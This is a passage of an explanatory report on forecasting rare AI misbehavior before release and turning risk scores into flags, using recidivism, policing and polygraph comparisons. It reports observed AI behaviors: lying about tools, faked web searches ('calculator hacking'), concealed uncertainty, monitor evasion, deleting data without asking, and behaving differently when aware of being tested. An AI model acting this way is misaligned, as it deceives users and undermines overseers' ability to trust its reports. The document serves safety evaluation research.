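| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
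| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was very accurate for lying about tools, where the rate tripled, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's record. It was worst for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was that the rate would fall to about a sixth of its old level, but it more than tripled. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected 17 cases in a million replies and found 352. Persistence, the rule that assumes the rate will stay the same, was also wrong, but by a factor of 3 instead of 21.

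To score a forecast, Williams and colleagues ask how surprising the real count is if the forecast is right. If a forecast gives a behavior the probability $p$ and the grader finds it in $K$ of $N$ replies, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\right],$$

and lower is better. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of persistence. The significance test asks how often the simulation would do at least this well if a coin flip decided, in each category, which method won by the observed margin. The answer is 66% of the time ($p=0.66$), so the result gives no support to the hypothesis that the simulation is better.

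The simulation may still be useful, even though the simple rule scored better overall. The score gives the most weight to common behaviors, so a few categories decided the result. The simulation did much worse than the rule on fabricated facts and better by almost as much on lying about tools. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have scored better overall. Twenty categories are too few to settle which method is better on average.

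Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat persistence in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is partly built into the comparison, since persistence assumes that rates won't change. Still, a safety team mostly wants warning of changes, which persistence can never provide. A sensible team would use the simulation for that warning and treat its exact numbers with suspicion.

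### How the predictions changed along the way

A preregistration is a dated public record of predictions and planned tests, filed before the results are known so that researchers can't later choose whichever test makes their method look best. Williams and colleagues filed theirs on March 6, 2026, which they say was before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the new forecasts were blind to the outcome, but they came too late for a developer to use in deciding about the release.

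After seeing the outcome, the team found two mistakes. One was in the calculation that turns adversarial-prompt results into forecast rates, and fixing it made that method a stronger rival to the simulation. The other was a typo in the preregistration, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made persistence look much worse than it was, because the rate for GPT-5.4 was 322.3. The table gives the p-values for each version. A small value is evidence that the simulation is better than its rival.

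| Version of the forecasts | Against persistence | Against adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, blind to the outcome | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcome | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The paper warns against treating the 0.047 as confirmation, because the team made the correction after seeing the data. The forecasts in the first row matter most for anticipatory flagging, because only they existed when a decision about release was still possible. They didn't clearly beat either alternative. The improved simulation may well do better, but showing that would require a new test in which the team files its forecasts before release and doesn't change them.

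A third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehavior would appear in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more. At that rate, 700,000 replies should contain about 20 cases, and the chance of fewer than 10 is about 0.5%. The team allowed for up to ten new kinds, which raises the chance of missing at least one to 5%. The audit of real traffic found none. But the calculation assumes that the audit detects every behavior that occurs ten times or more. The only evidence for this is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, a fairly common behavior, when it first appeared in GPT-5.1.

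### Unfaithful test or changed traffic

A forecast can fail because the test environment differs from the real product or because people start asking for different things. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real traffic after release. The model and the conversations match real use, so apart from sampling noise, any gap between these replies and those in the real product must come from the environment. They also compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the older prefixes from GPT-5.2. The model and the environment are the same in both sets, so that gap measures the effect of changed traffic.

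The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one in the calculator hacking forecast. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software that called the model differently from the live product, and says it has since fixed this. If that suspicion is right, the worst errors were partly due to an engineering fault. The two kinds of error can also cancel each other out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the environment was realistic.

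Traffic also changes while a model stays in service. For the typical category, misbehavior rates varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also updating the model's instructions during those periods. Prefixes from the latest weeks might therefore give better forecasts. But using recent data would also help persistence, which could use last week's rate instead of an average over months.

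Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the team had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw one real and one simulated ending and tried to pick the real one. Without the extra help, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Simulated endings that look real to a judge can still give the wrong rate of misbehavior, so they still need to be checked against real traffic.

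OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor checked replies for misbehavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 73 replies by the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 by GPT-6 Astra, a fall of 53%. Because the counts are small, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, if the two counts are treated as independent. In this test the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning more often showed awareness of being tested. The comparison is good evidence that Astra behaves better on replayed tasks, and somewhat weaker evidence about its behavior on new ones.

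Outsiders can make rougher forecasts using public data. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method picked the better of two models 64% of the time. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the grader couldn't read it either, the error for the honesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though chance could explain that difference. An independent auditor could use these forecasts to notice a tenfold rise in some behavior, but not a rise of 50%.

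### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI estimates that the simulation can't measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A popular chatbot would regularly produce a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, but that failure has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast rare failures from tests in which they never occur. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the behavior its *elicitation probability*. It measures how close a query came to producing the behavior, even if the reply was harmless. A few risky queries among thousands often account for most of the danger.

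The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$ and spreads out the very small probabilities. Statisticians have found that the highest values in large samples from many different distributions follow one of a few standard patterns. If the scores follow the pattern called the Gumbel distribution, then among the riskiest queries the logarithm of the share scoring at least $\psi$ falls along a straight line, $a\psi+b$. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment with $n$ queries, the riskiest one should be near the level that a share $1/n$ of queries reach. Setting $\log(1/n)=a\psi+b$ gives

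$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

Because $a$ is negative, the score rises by the same amount each time $n$ grows tenfold.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least 1 in 100. The score rises by about 0.69 between these two thresholds. If it rises by the same amount with each further tenfold step in rarity, the probability is 1 in 10 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1 in 3 for the riskiest in 100,000. A model that would almost certainly pass the test would face at least one query in deployment that gets a harmful answer about a third of the time.

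Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used some of them as the test, from which they forecast the highest elicitation probability among the rest. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including smaller tests, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but a developer who acts on them will hold back some harmless models.

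The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, which is much larger than these shares suggest. The forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. Many of the probabilities were so tiny that even such an error has no practical importance. Another reason for caution is that most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, because it can be calculated without sampling, but a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many other words. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

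The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. That is plausible for ordinary use from one month to the next, but it is a poor assumption for attackers, who change their queries when a model refuses, and for users who find new uses for a more capable model. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000. A company that tests 1,000 queries and then serves a billion would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million, from a line fitted to only ten points.

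### Making rare failures more common

The method of Jones and colleagues needs the elicitation probability of each query, and repeated sampling is a slow way to estimate a small probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show how much harmful behavior a test can miss if it checks only one reply per request. They gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no tricks. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied when judged only on their most likely reply, each giving a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests and Qwen to 64%.

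To avoid drawing 10,000 replies each time, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activations that pushes it away from refusing. This version gives harmful replies far more often, and they correct for that by weighting each reply. If $p(x)$ is the chance that the original model gives reply $x$, $q(x)$ the chance that the unsafe version gives it, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ replies is

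$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

For example, suppose that 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to produce each of them. Each harmful reply then counts as a thousandth of a reply, so the estimated rate for the original model is 0.05 in 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, drawing 500 replies from the original model would give only a 5% chance of seeing any harmful ones.

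The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That comparison can't confirm probabilities much below 1 in 10,000, because ordinary sampling rarely finds behavior that uncommon. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and nobody has a practical way to check those directly.

The method can go badly wrong if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose the original model's typical failure is a polite, indirect answer, while the unsafe version nearly always answers bluntly. The sample will then contain almost none of the original's typical failures, and the estimate will usually be far too low. If one does appear, its very large weight will make the estimate jump. A developer may not notice the problem, because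 the sample can still contain plenty of harmful replies.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model rather than the unsafe version, which removes the risk of a badly matched substitute. They pause the model while it is writing and shift sampling effort toward the unfinished replies that look most likely to end in the rare event. The method depends on being able to identify those replies early.

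Even a perfect estimate for one query is little help in predicting how a model will behave in use, because wording matters so much. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the harmful requests, each in 25 ordinary ways. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. A forecast therefore needs many wordings, drawn in the proportions that real users would produce. The study did predict the riskiest queries in a larger set from a smaller one, but it split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question were almost certainly in both sets, and predicting the risk of new questions would be a harder test.

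The methods above require access to the model's weights, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses one that needs only the model's replies. This method, borrowed from engineering, breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, if 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those a very long one, and 20% of those an endless one, the chance of an endless reply is $0.1\times0.1\times0.2$, or 1 in 500. At each stage, the method makes small changes to the worst prompts so far and keeps those that remain at least as bad. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimated the chance of runaway replies from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

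The prompts, however, are strings of word fragments selected by a mathematical rule, so they don't reflect what users ask. Eshra and colleagues say the results are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often a behavior occurs in deployment. A developer could use the results to decide which of two models to examine more closely, but not to set a threshold such as 10 failures per 100,000 turns.

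### Two facts about a defendant

Criminologists have had much longer to compare elaborate forecasts with simple ones. In the best-known comparison, *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to test the commercial risk score COMPAS. COMPAS correctly predicted whether police would arrest a defendant again within two years about 65% of the time. A simple statistical rule that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time.

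The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, though its developer replied that the recidivism score uses only six of them. Either way, the extra information did not improve accuracy in these data. Dressel and Farid also gave short descriptions of the defendants to people recruited online who had no particular expertise. Individually, these people were slightly less accurate than COMPAS, but the majority vote of their answers was about as accurate.

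In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same result. But Dressel and Farid had told people after each answer whether they were right, and judges rarely get such quick feedback. Without it, people did markedly worse. The algorithms also beat people on three other datasets, and when both were given additional risk factors, which people seemed unable to use well.

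In one of these comparisons, the algorithm was right nearly 90% of the time and people only about 60%. They were predicting arrest for a violent crime, which happened to about 11% of defendants, so a rule that predicts no violence from anyone would have been right about 89% of the time. People did poorly because they predicted far too much violence, but the algorithm's high accuracy doesn't show that it could tell dangerous defendants from harmless ones. Accuracy is a nearly worthless measure when the outcome is rare, as most AI misbehavior is.

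Lin and colleagues' reply is persuasive about untrained people but does much less to weaken the case for the two-variable rule. It shows that statistics often beat intuition, and a rule based on age and convictions is itself statistical. Richer data may help an algorithm in some places, so a court should test the algorithm on its own records before paying for it. If the longer score doesn't predict better, the short rule is preferable because a defendant can understand it and check the inputs.

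These results apply to AI only by analogy, and their lesson is about procedure. COMPAS had been in use for years before outsiders published this comparison, but a developer of AI forecasts can compare them with a simple rule before anyone relies on them.

### A two-variable rule for AI

For a new model, one candidate rule uses the real rates of the last two models and takes their geometric average, which is the square root of the two rates multiplied together. It requires no test of the new model at all. Williams and colleagues published enough rates to try it on nine kinds of disallowed content in GPT-5.4. In this table, an error of 2 means that the forecast was half or twice the actual rate:

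| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate as GPT-5.2 (persistence) | 1.4 | 5 |
| Average of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Adversarial prompts | 1.9 | over 30 |
| Deployment simulation | 1.5 | 3.5 |

On these nine categories, which don't include calculator hacking, the simulation did about as well as the average of two old rates. Nine categories from one release is a small sample, and the averaging rule has an unfair advantage because it was easy to propose once the results were public. But a developer who saw only the first and last rows might credit the simulation with preventing the largest errors, even though averaging two old rates prevents them almost as well.

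The same data suggest that the simulation is more useful for forecasting how a rate changes between releases than for forecasting the rate itself. For harassment, the simulated rates of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were nearly equal, at 37.6 and 36.5 per 100,000, while the real rate for GPT-5.2 was 56.0. The simulation evidently underestimates harassment by both models. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of GPT-5.4's simulated rate to GPT-5.2's removes that shared error and gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer than 36.5 to the actual 63.4. Across the nine categories, this method has a median error of 1.25. It did worse than persistence for the previous release, GPT-5.2, so a team should preregister it as a competing forecast for the next release before trusting it.

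Developers should therefore report every forecast alongside persistence and a two-input rule, and should name both rules and the scoring method before release. They should give results for all categories together as well as for those that changed, because no one knows which categories will change until after release. A forecast that is less accurate than these rules on average may still be useful if it gives early warning of large changes, but the developer should then report how often its warnings were false.

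Persistence needs an adjustment when failures are rare. If the old model had no failures in a million replies, a forecast of exactly zero looks perfect until the first failure, then gets an infinitely bad score. Jeffreys smoothing avoids this by adding half a failure to the count, which turns zero in a million into about 1 in 2 million. The line of Jones and colleagues and the samplers that followed it should have to beat that forecast on a later deployment. So far, researchers have mainly compared them with other statistical methods, on queries they generated themselves or took from benchmarks.

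Forecasts for individual deployments need different inputs. For the bank's agent, the tutor and the other two, two reasonable inputs would be the past failure rate on the same kind of task and whether the agent can change anything outside the conversation. A safety team can look up both in a few minutes. If a detailed risk score ranks past deployments no better than these two facts, the team should use the facts instead and spend the time saved reading logs.

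## Turning a risk score into a flag when misbehavior is rare

Once a safety team has a risk score for each deployment, it has to choose a cutoff above which it will act. When misbehavior is rare, most flags will be wrong at almost any cutoff, even with a good predictor. Whether flagging is still worthwhile depends on what the team does after a flag and how easily it can check one.

### How many flags are right

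Let $b$ be the base rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $F$ the false positive rate. Of all cases, a share $Se\,b$ misbehave and get a flag, and a share $F(1-b)$ behave well and get one anyway. The positive predictive value (PPV) is therefore

$$PPV=\frac{Se\,b}{Se\,b+F(1-b)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule, and it is easier to use in the form of odds:

$$\frac{PPV}{1-PPV}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{Se}{F}.$$

A flag multiplies the odds of misbehavior by the *likelihood ratio*, $Se/F$. A very good detector, one that catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, has a likelihood ratio of 90. The table applies this ratio to the rates of severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat (1.9%) and calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 (35 per 100,000), and to the rate of 4.6 per 100,000 used in earlier examples.

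| Base rate | Bad cases flagged, per 100,000 | Good cases flagged, per 100,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 1,710 | 981 | 64% |
| 35 per 100,000 | 31.5 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 4.6 per 100,000 | 4.1 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

The detector is equally good in every row. The number of false flags hardly changes, but there are far fewer real cases to find.

A forecaster will usually be less accurate than a detector because it has no transcript to read. A typical recidivism score might catch 60% of the people who reoffend and flag 30% of those who don't, for a likelihood ratio of 2. The next table applies this score to base rates of 45% and 1.9%. The first is about the share of defendants in the Broward County records whom police arrested again within two years.

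| Base rate | Bad cases flagged, per 100,000 | Good cases flagged, per 100,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 27,000 | 16,500 | 62% |
| 1.9% | 1,140 | 29,430 | 3.7% |

A court might tolerate 62% for some purposes. At a base rate of 1.9%, the same forecaster flags almost a third of all cases, and 96% of those flags are wrong. Recidivism scores are only an analogy for AI forecasts, and a forecaster of individual deployments could be better or worse.

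### What accuracy and the ROC curve hide

Overall accuracy is no more useful here than it was for violent crime. At a base rate of 4.6 per 100,000, a rule that never flags anything classifies 99.995% of cases correctly, compared with 99.0% for the 90% detector.

Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) instead. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Sensitivity depends only on the bad cases and the false positive rate only on the good ones, so the base rate doesn't affect the area. A detector's AUROC would be the same in all three rows of the first table, even though the share of flags that are correct falls from 64% to 0.4%.

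AUROC also averages over cutoffs that nobody would use. A detector that identifies one-fifth of bad cases with certainty but can't distinguish the rest from good cases has an AUROC of 0.6. A detector that scores all bad cases slightly higher on average than good ones can have the same AUROC. If the team can tolerate false flags on only 0.1% of good cases, the first detector still catches 20% of misbehavior, while the second catches about 0.3% if its scores follow bell curves.

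A common alternative is the precision–recall curve, which plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall) and so reflects the share of flags that are false. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the widespread view that the area under this curve is always the better measure for rare outcomes. The areas under the ROC and precision–recall curves are both weighted averages over the false positive rate, but the precision–recall area gives more weight to the cases with the highest scores, which suits a team that can examine only a few flags. The precision–recall area also depends on the base rate in the test set, so a figure from a test in which half the cases are bad is a poor guide to performance in deployment.

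A developer should report sensitivity at the false positive rates it could tolerate, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and the share of flags that would be correct at the base rate it expects in use. Readers who expect a different base rate can then recalculate that share.

### Violence scores, crime maps and polygraphs

The best evidence on scores like those used to predict reoffending comes from *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012). It combined 73 samples, with 24,847 people in 13 countries, and covered nine widely used tools. The original researchers supplied unpublished figures for about 60% of these people. The main analysis counted a rating of "moderate" or "high" risk as a flag.

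The tools for predicting violence flagged 92% of the people who went on to commit it, but also 64% of those who didn't. In the median sample, 41% of flagged people committed violence, only about nine percentage points above the median base rate of 32%. A "low" rating was more informative, because 91% of the people who received one committed no violence, compared with about 68% of everyone assessed. Fazel and colleagues conclude that the tools can screen out low-risk people but should not be the sole basis for detention, sentencing or release.

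The median AUROC for violence was 0.72, similar to that of the scores doctors use to predict heart disease. But a false alarm about heart disease may lead to an unnecessary prescription, while one about violence may keep someone locked up, so the same AUROC can be good enough for one decision and far too low for another.

A later review found that some of the same tools were no more accurate. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of 10,460 patients discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. For the four tools with enough good data, the pooled AUROC for violence ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. Only nine of the studies reported sensitivity, specificity or predictive values, so a hospital could not have used the others to work out how many of its flags would be wrong. Only one study checked calibration.

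Fewer than 0.5% of the company Geolitica's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a reported crime, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). Journalists compared predictions from February 25 to December 18, 2018, with police reports, and counted a prediction as correct if the right type of crime occurred in the predicted place during the predicted shift. They left out the 129 predictions where an officer had visited the place, since a patrol might have deterred the crime. This left almost all of the data, because Plainfield's police hardly used the software.

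Of the software's 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault in Plainfield, 32 (0.6%) were correct. Its burglary predictions were correct 0.1% of the time. But the software made 80 predictions a day, and Plainfield had only about one reported crime a day of the types it predicted. If each crime could match only one prediction, even a perfect forecaster that had to make 80 predictions a day would have been right 1.4% of the time.

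The software was also better than chance. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 465 squares of the size used in the check, and a shift lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). A square and shift picked at random had about a 0.05% chance of containing a reported robbery or aggravated assault. The software's hit rate was around 12 times that. The Markup's conclusion that the software did only slightly better than darts thrown at a map seems too harsh for these crimes.

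Beating random choice is easy, however, when crime is concentrated in a few places. In a Seattle study that The Markup cites, half of reported crimes occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks, so anyone who watched those blocks would have beaten random choice by a factor of 11. The Plainfield check didn't compare the software with a map of past crimes, which would have been the most useful comparison for a police chief deciding whether to buy the software.

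Rarity is an even greater problem in the search for spies. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee calculated what would happen if a US agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. The committee assumed an AUROC of 0.90, higher than it expected real polygraphs to achieve.

| Cutoff | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
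|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% |

With the lenient cutoff, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass. The same test would look excellent in a criminal investigation where half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, because between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the cutoff.

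The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. The Department of Energy later cut its testing program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but unless the remaining group contains a larger share of spies, each alarm is just as likely to be false.

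None of these error rates carries over to AI systems, though the arithmetic does.

### Setting the cutoff from costs

Let $p$ be the probability that a deployment will misbehave, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false flag and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and not flagging has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

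$$p>\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule and warns against measuring the costs from different baselines. One public dataset on bank loans set the cost of rejecting a good customer at 1 and of rejecting a bad one at 0, although the bank's cash flow is the same after either rejection. A safety team could easily make the same mistake by assigning no cost to a correct flag, even though blocking a release loses the same sales whether or not the model would have misbehaved.

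To avoid this, the team can define $C_{FN}$ as how much more a miss costs than a correct flag. If the response costs $r$ and would prevent harm worth $h$, then $C_{FP}=r$ and $C_{FN}=h-r$, and the cutoff is $r/h$.

Using invented figures, suppose misbehavior by the bank's agent that can move money would cost $5 million. Extra logging costs $20,000 in staff time and would halve the harm by catching problems sooner, so the cutoff for logging is 20,000/2,500,000, or 0.8%. Blocking the release costs $2 million in lost business and would prevent all of the harm, so its cutoff is 40%.

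If the three base rates in the first table were rates per deployment, flags that are right 64% or 3% of the time would justify extra logging, but flags that are right 0.4% of the time would not. Only flags that are right 64% of the time would justify blocking.

Even then, blocking is the best choice only if the team's sole alternative is to do nothing. At a 64% risk, doing nothing has an expected cost of $3.2 million, blocking costs $2 million, and logging costs about $1.6 million, including the harm it fails to prevent. If logging is available, blocking is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 79%. A developer should therefore compare each response with the next cheapest one rather than with doing nothing.

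A flag is also useless if it doesn't change the decision. With the weaker forecaster and a base rate of 1.9%, flagged deployments have a 3.7% risk and the others have a 1.1% risk. Both risks are above the 0.8% cutoff for logging and far below the cutoff for blocking, so the team should log every deployment and block none. The forecaster would help only with a response whose cutoff lies between 1.1% and 3.7%.

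Medical researchers have a measure that reveals this, called *net benefit*. As *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. With $n$ cases, $TP$ true positives, $FP$ false positives and a cutoff of $t$,

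$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

At the 0.8% cutoff and a base rate of 1.9%, the 90% detector has a net benefit of 17.0 per 1,000 deployments, equivalent to catching 17 bad deployments with no false flags. Logging every deployment has a net benefit of 11.1, and the weaker forecaster has 9.0. Using the forecaster is therefore worse than logging everything, which a table of sensitivities would not have made obvious.

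*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends comparing net benefit over a range of cutoffs, because people weigh the two errors differently. Net benefit over that range is a better summary than AUROC for choosing between predictors, but it needs a realistic base rate.

A cutoff based on costs also works only if the scores are true probabilities. Many detectors learn from test sets in which half the cases are bad, and their scores are then far too high for real use. Elkan gives a correction for a change in base rate from $b$ to $b'$. In terms of odds, it is

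$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

A score of 90% from a balanced test set becomes 15% when the base rate is 1.9%, and 0.3% when it is 35 per 100,000. In the bank example, a team that skipped the correction would block a release that needs only extra logging. The formula assumes that the bad and good cases in use each resemble their counterparts in the test. Even with corrected scores, a single cutoff can produce different error rates for different groups of deployments.

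Harms are often harder to estimate than probabilities. If the harm in the bank example could be anywhere from $500,000 to $50 million, the cutoff for logging could be from 8% to 0.08%. For polygraph screening, the National Research Council advised against a numerical cost-benefit analysis, because the evidence for many of the inputs was weak and no common scale existed for harms as different as espionage and damaged morale. The committee still thought that decision makers should see how many errors of each kind to expect. A developer who can't estimate the loss from a catastrophic failure in dollars can at least calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision.

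The harm from a false flag also depends on its timing. The National Research Council's appendix on decision analysis notes that a false positive does much less harm before hiring than after, when an employee has skills that the agency would struggle to replace. A false flag on an AI system probably also does less harm before launch than after customers depend on it, which is a reason to use a lower cutoff in pre-launch tests.

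### Whether low base rates doom flagging

The case against flagging rare misbehavior rests on how accurate a detector would have to be. At a base rate of 4.6 per 100,000, a detector with 90% sensitivity could wrongly flag only about 4 good cases in 100,000 if half of its flags are to be right. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of good cases would have to cut its false flags by a factor of about 240. In its polygraph calculations, the National Research Council found that the base rate affected the number of false positives per true positive much more than the test's accuracy or cutoff did, so modest improvements to a detector won't be enough.

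False flags can also do unintended damage. At one point the CIA had several hundred employees with unresolved polygraph results, which in effect suspended officers, sometimes for years. Officials who treat a pass as proof of innocence may also relax other precautions, although a pass adds little to what they already know, which is that almost nobody is a spy.

These are strong reasons not to block a release because of a single flag, but much weaker reasons not to respond in a cheaper way. In the bank example, a flag that is right 3% of the time leads to extra logging for about 33 deployments for every one that would misbehave. The logging costs $660,000 and prevents harm worth $2.5 million. The flag is therefore worth using even though it is usually wrong, provided that nobody treats it as proof that a deployment will misbehave.

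A second test can make a more serious response reasonable. In medicine, a cheap test such as a mammogram selects people for a more accurate and more invasive one, such as a biopsy. If the errors of two tests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose that a second detector, also with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, rechecks everything the original detector flags at a base rate of 35 per 100,000. It would confirm about 10 of the 1,000 false flags and about 28 of the 31.5 correct ones. The share of flags that are right would rise from 3% to 74%, but the pair would catch 81% of misbehavior instead of 90%.

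That result depends almost entirely on the two detectors making independent errors. In the next table, the second detector's sensitivity stays the same, and only how often it repeats the first detector's false flags changes.

| Share of false flags that the second detector repeats | Share of flags that are right after both |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 74% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 5% |

In the middle row, the two detectors' errors on good cases have a correlation of only about 0.09, which would be easy to overlook in a validation report.

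Graders built on related language models are unlikely to make independent errors. Two versions of one model share much of their training, so they may misread an unusual transcript in the same way. Even unrelated models share errors if they get the same written instructions or lack the same facts.

The polygraph committee described a similar problem with human examiners. Averaging the scores of several examiners who work independently on a chart tends to cancel out their individual quirks. If they all follow a precise but mistaken scoring rule, however, they will agree more and still be wrong. High agreement between two graders is therefore no evidence that their flags are right.

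Disagreement between scorers also isn't evidence that they are independent. The five benchmark scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared disagreed widely, but much of the disagreement came from differences in strictness. A strict scorer may flag almost everything that a lenient one flags, and much more, so using it to recheck the lenient scorer's flags would remove almost none of the false ones.

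A developer can measure the overlap directly by collecting 300 transcripts that one grader flagged and people then judged harmless, and running the second grader on them. If the errors are independent, a second grader with a 1% false positive rate should flag about three. If it flags 30, the middle row of the table applies. The developer needs to repeat the check whenever either grader or its instructions change.

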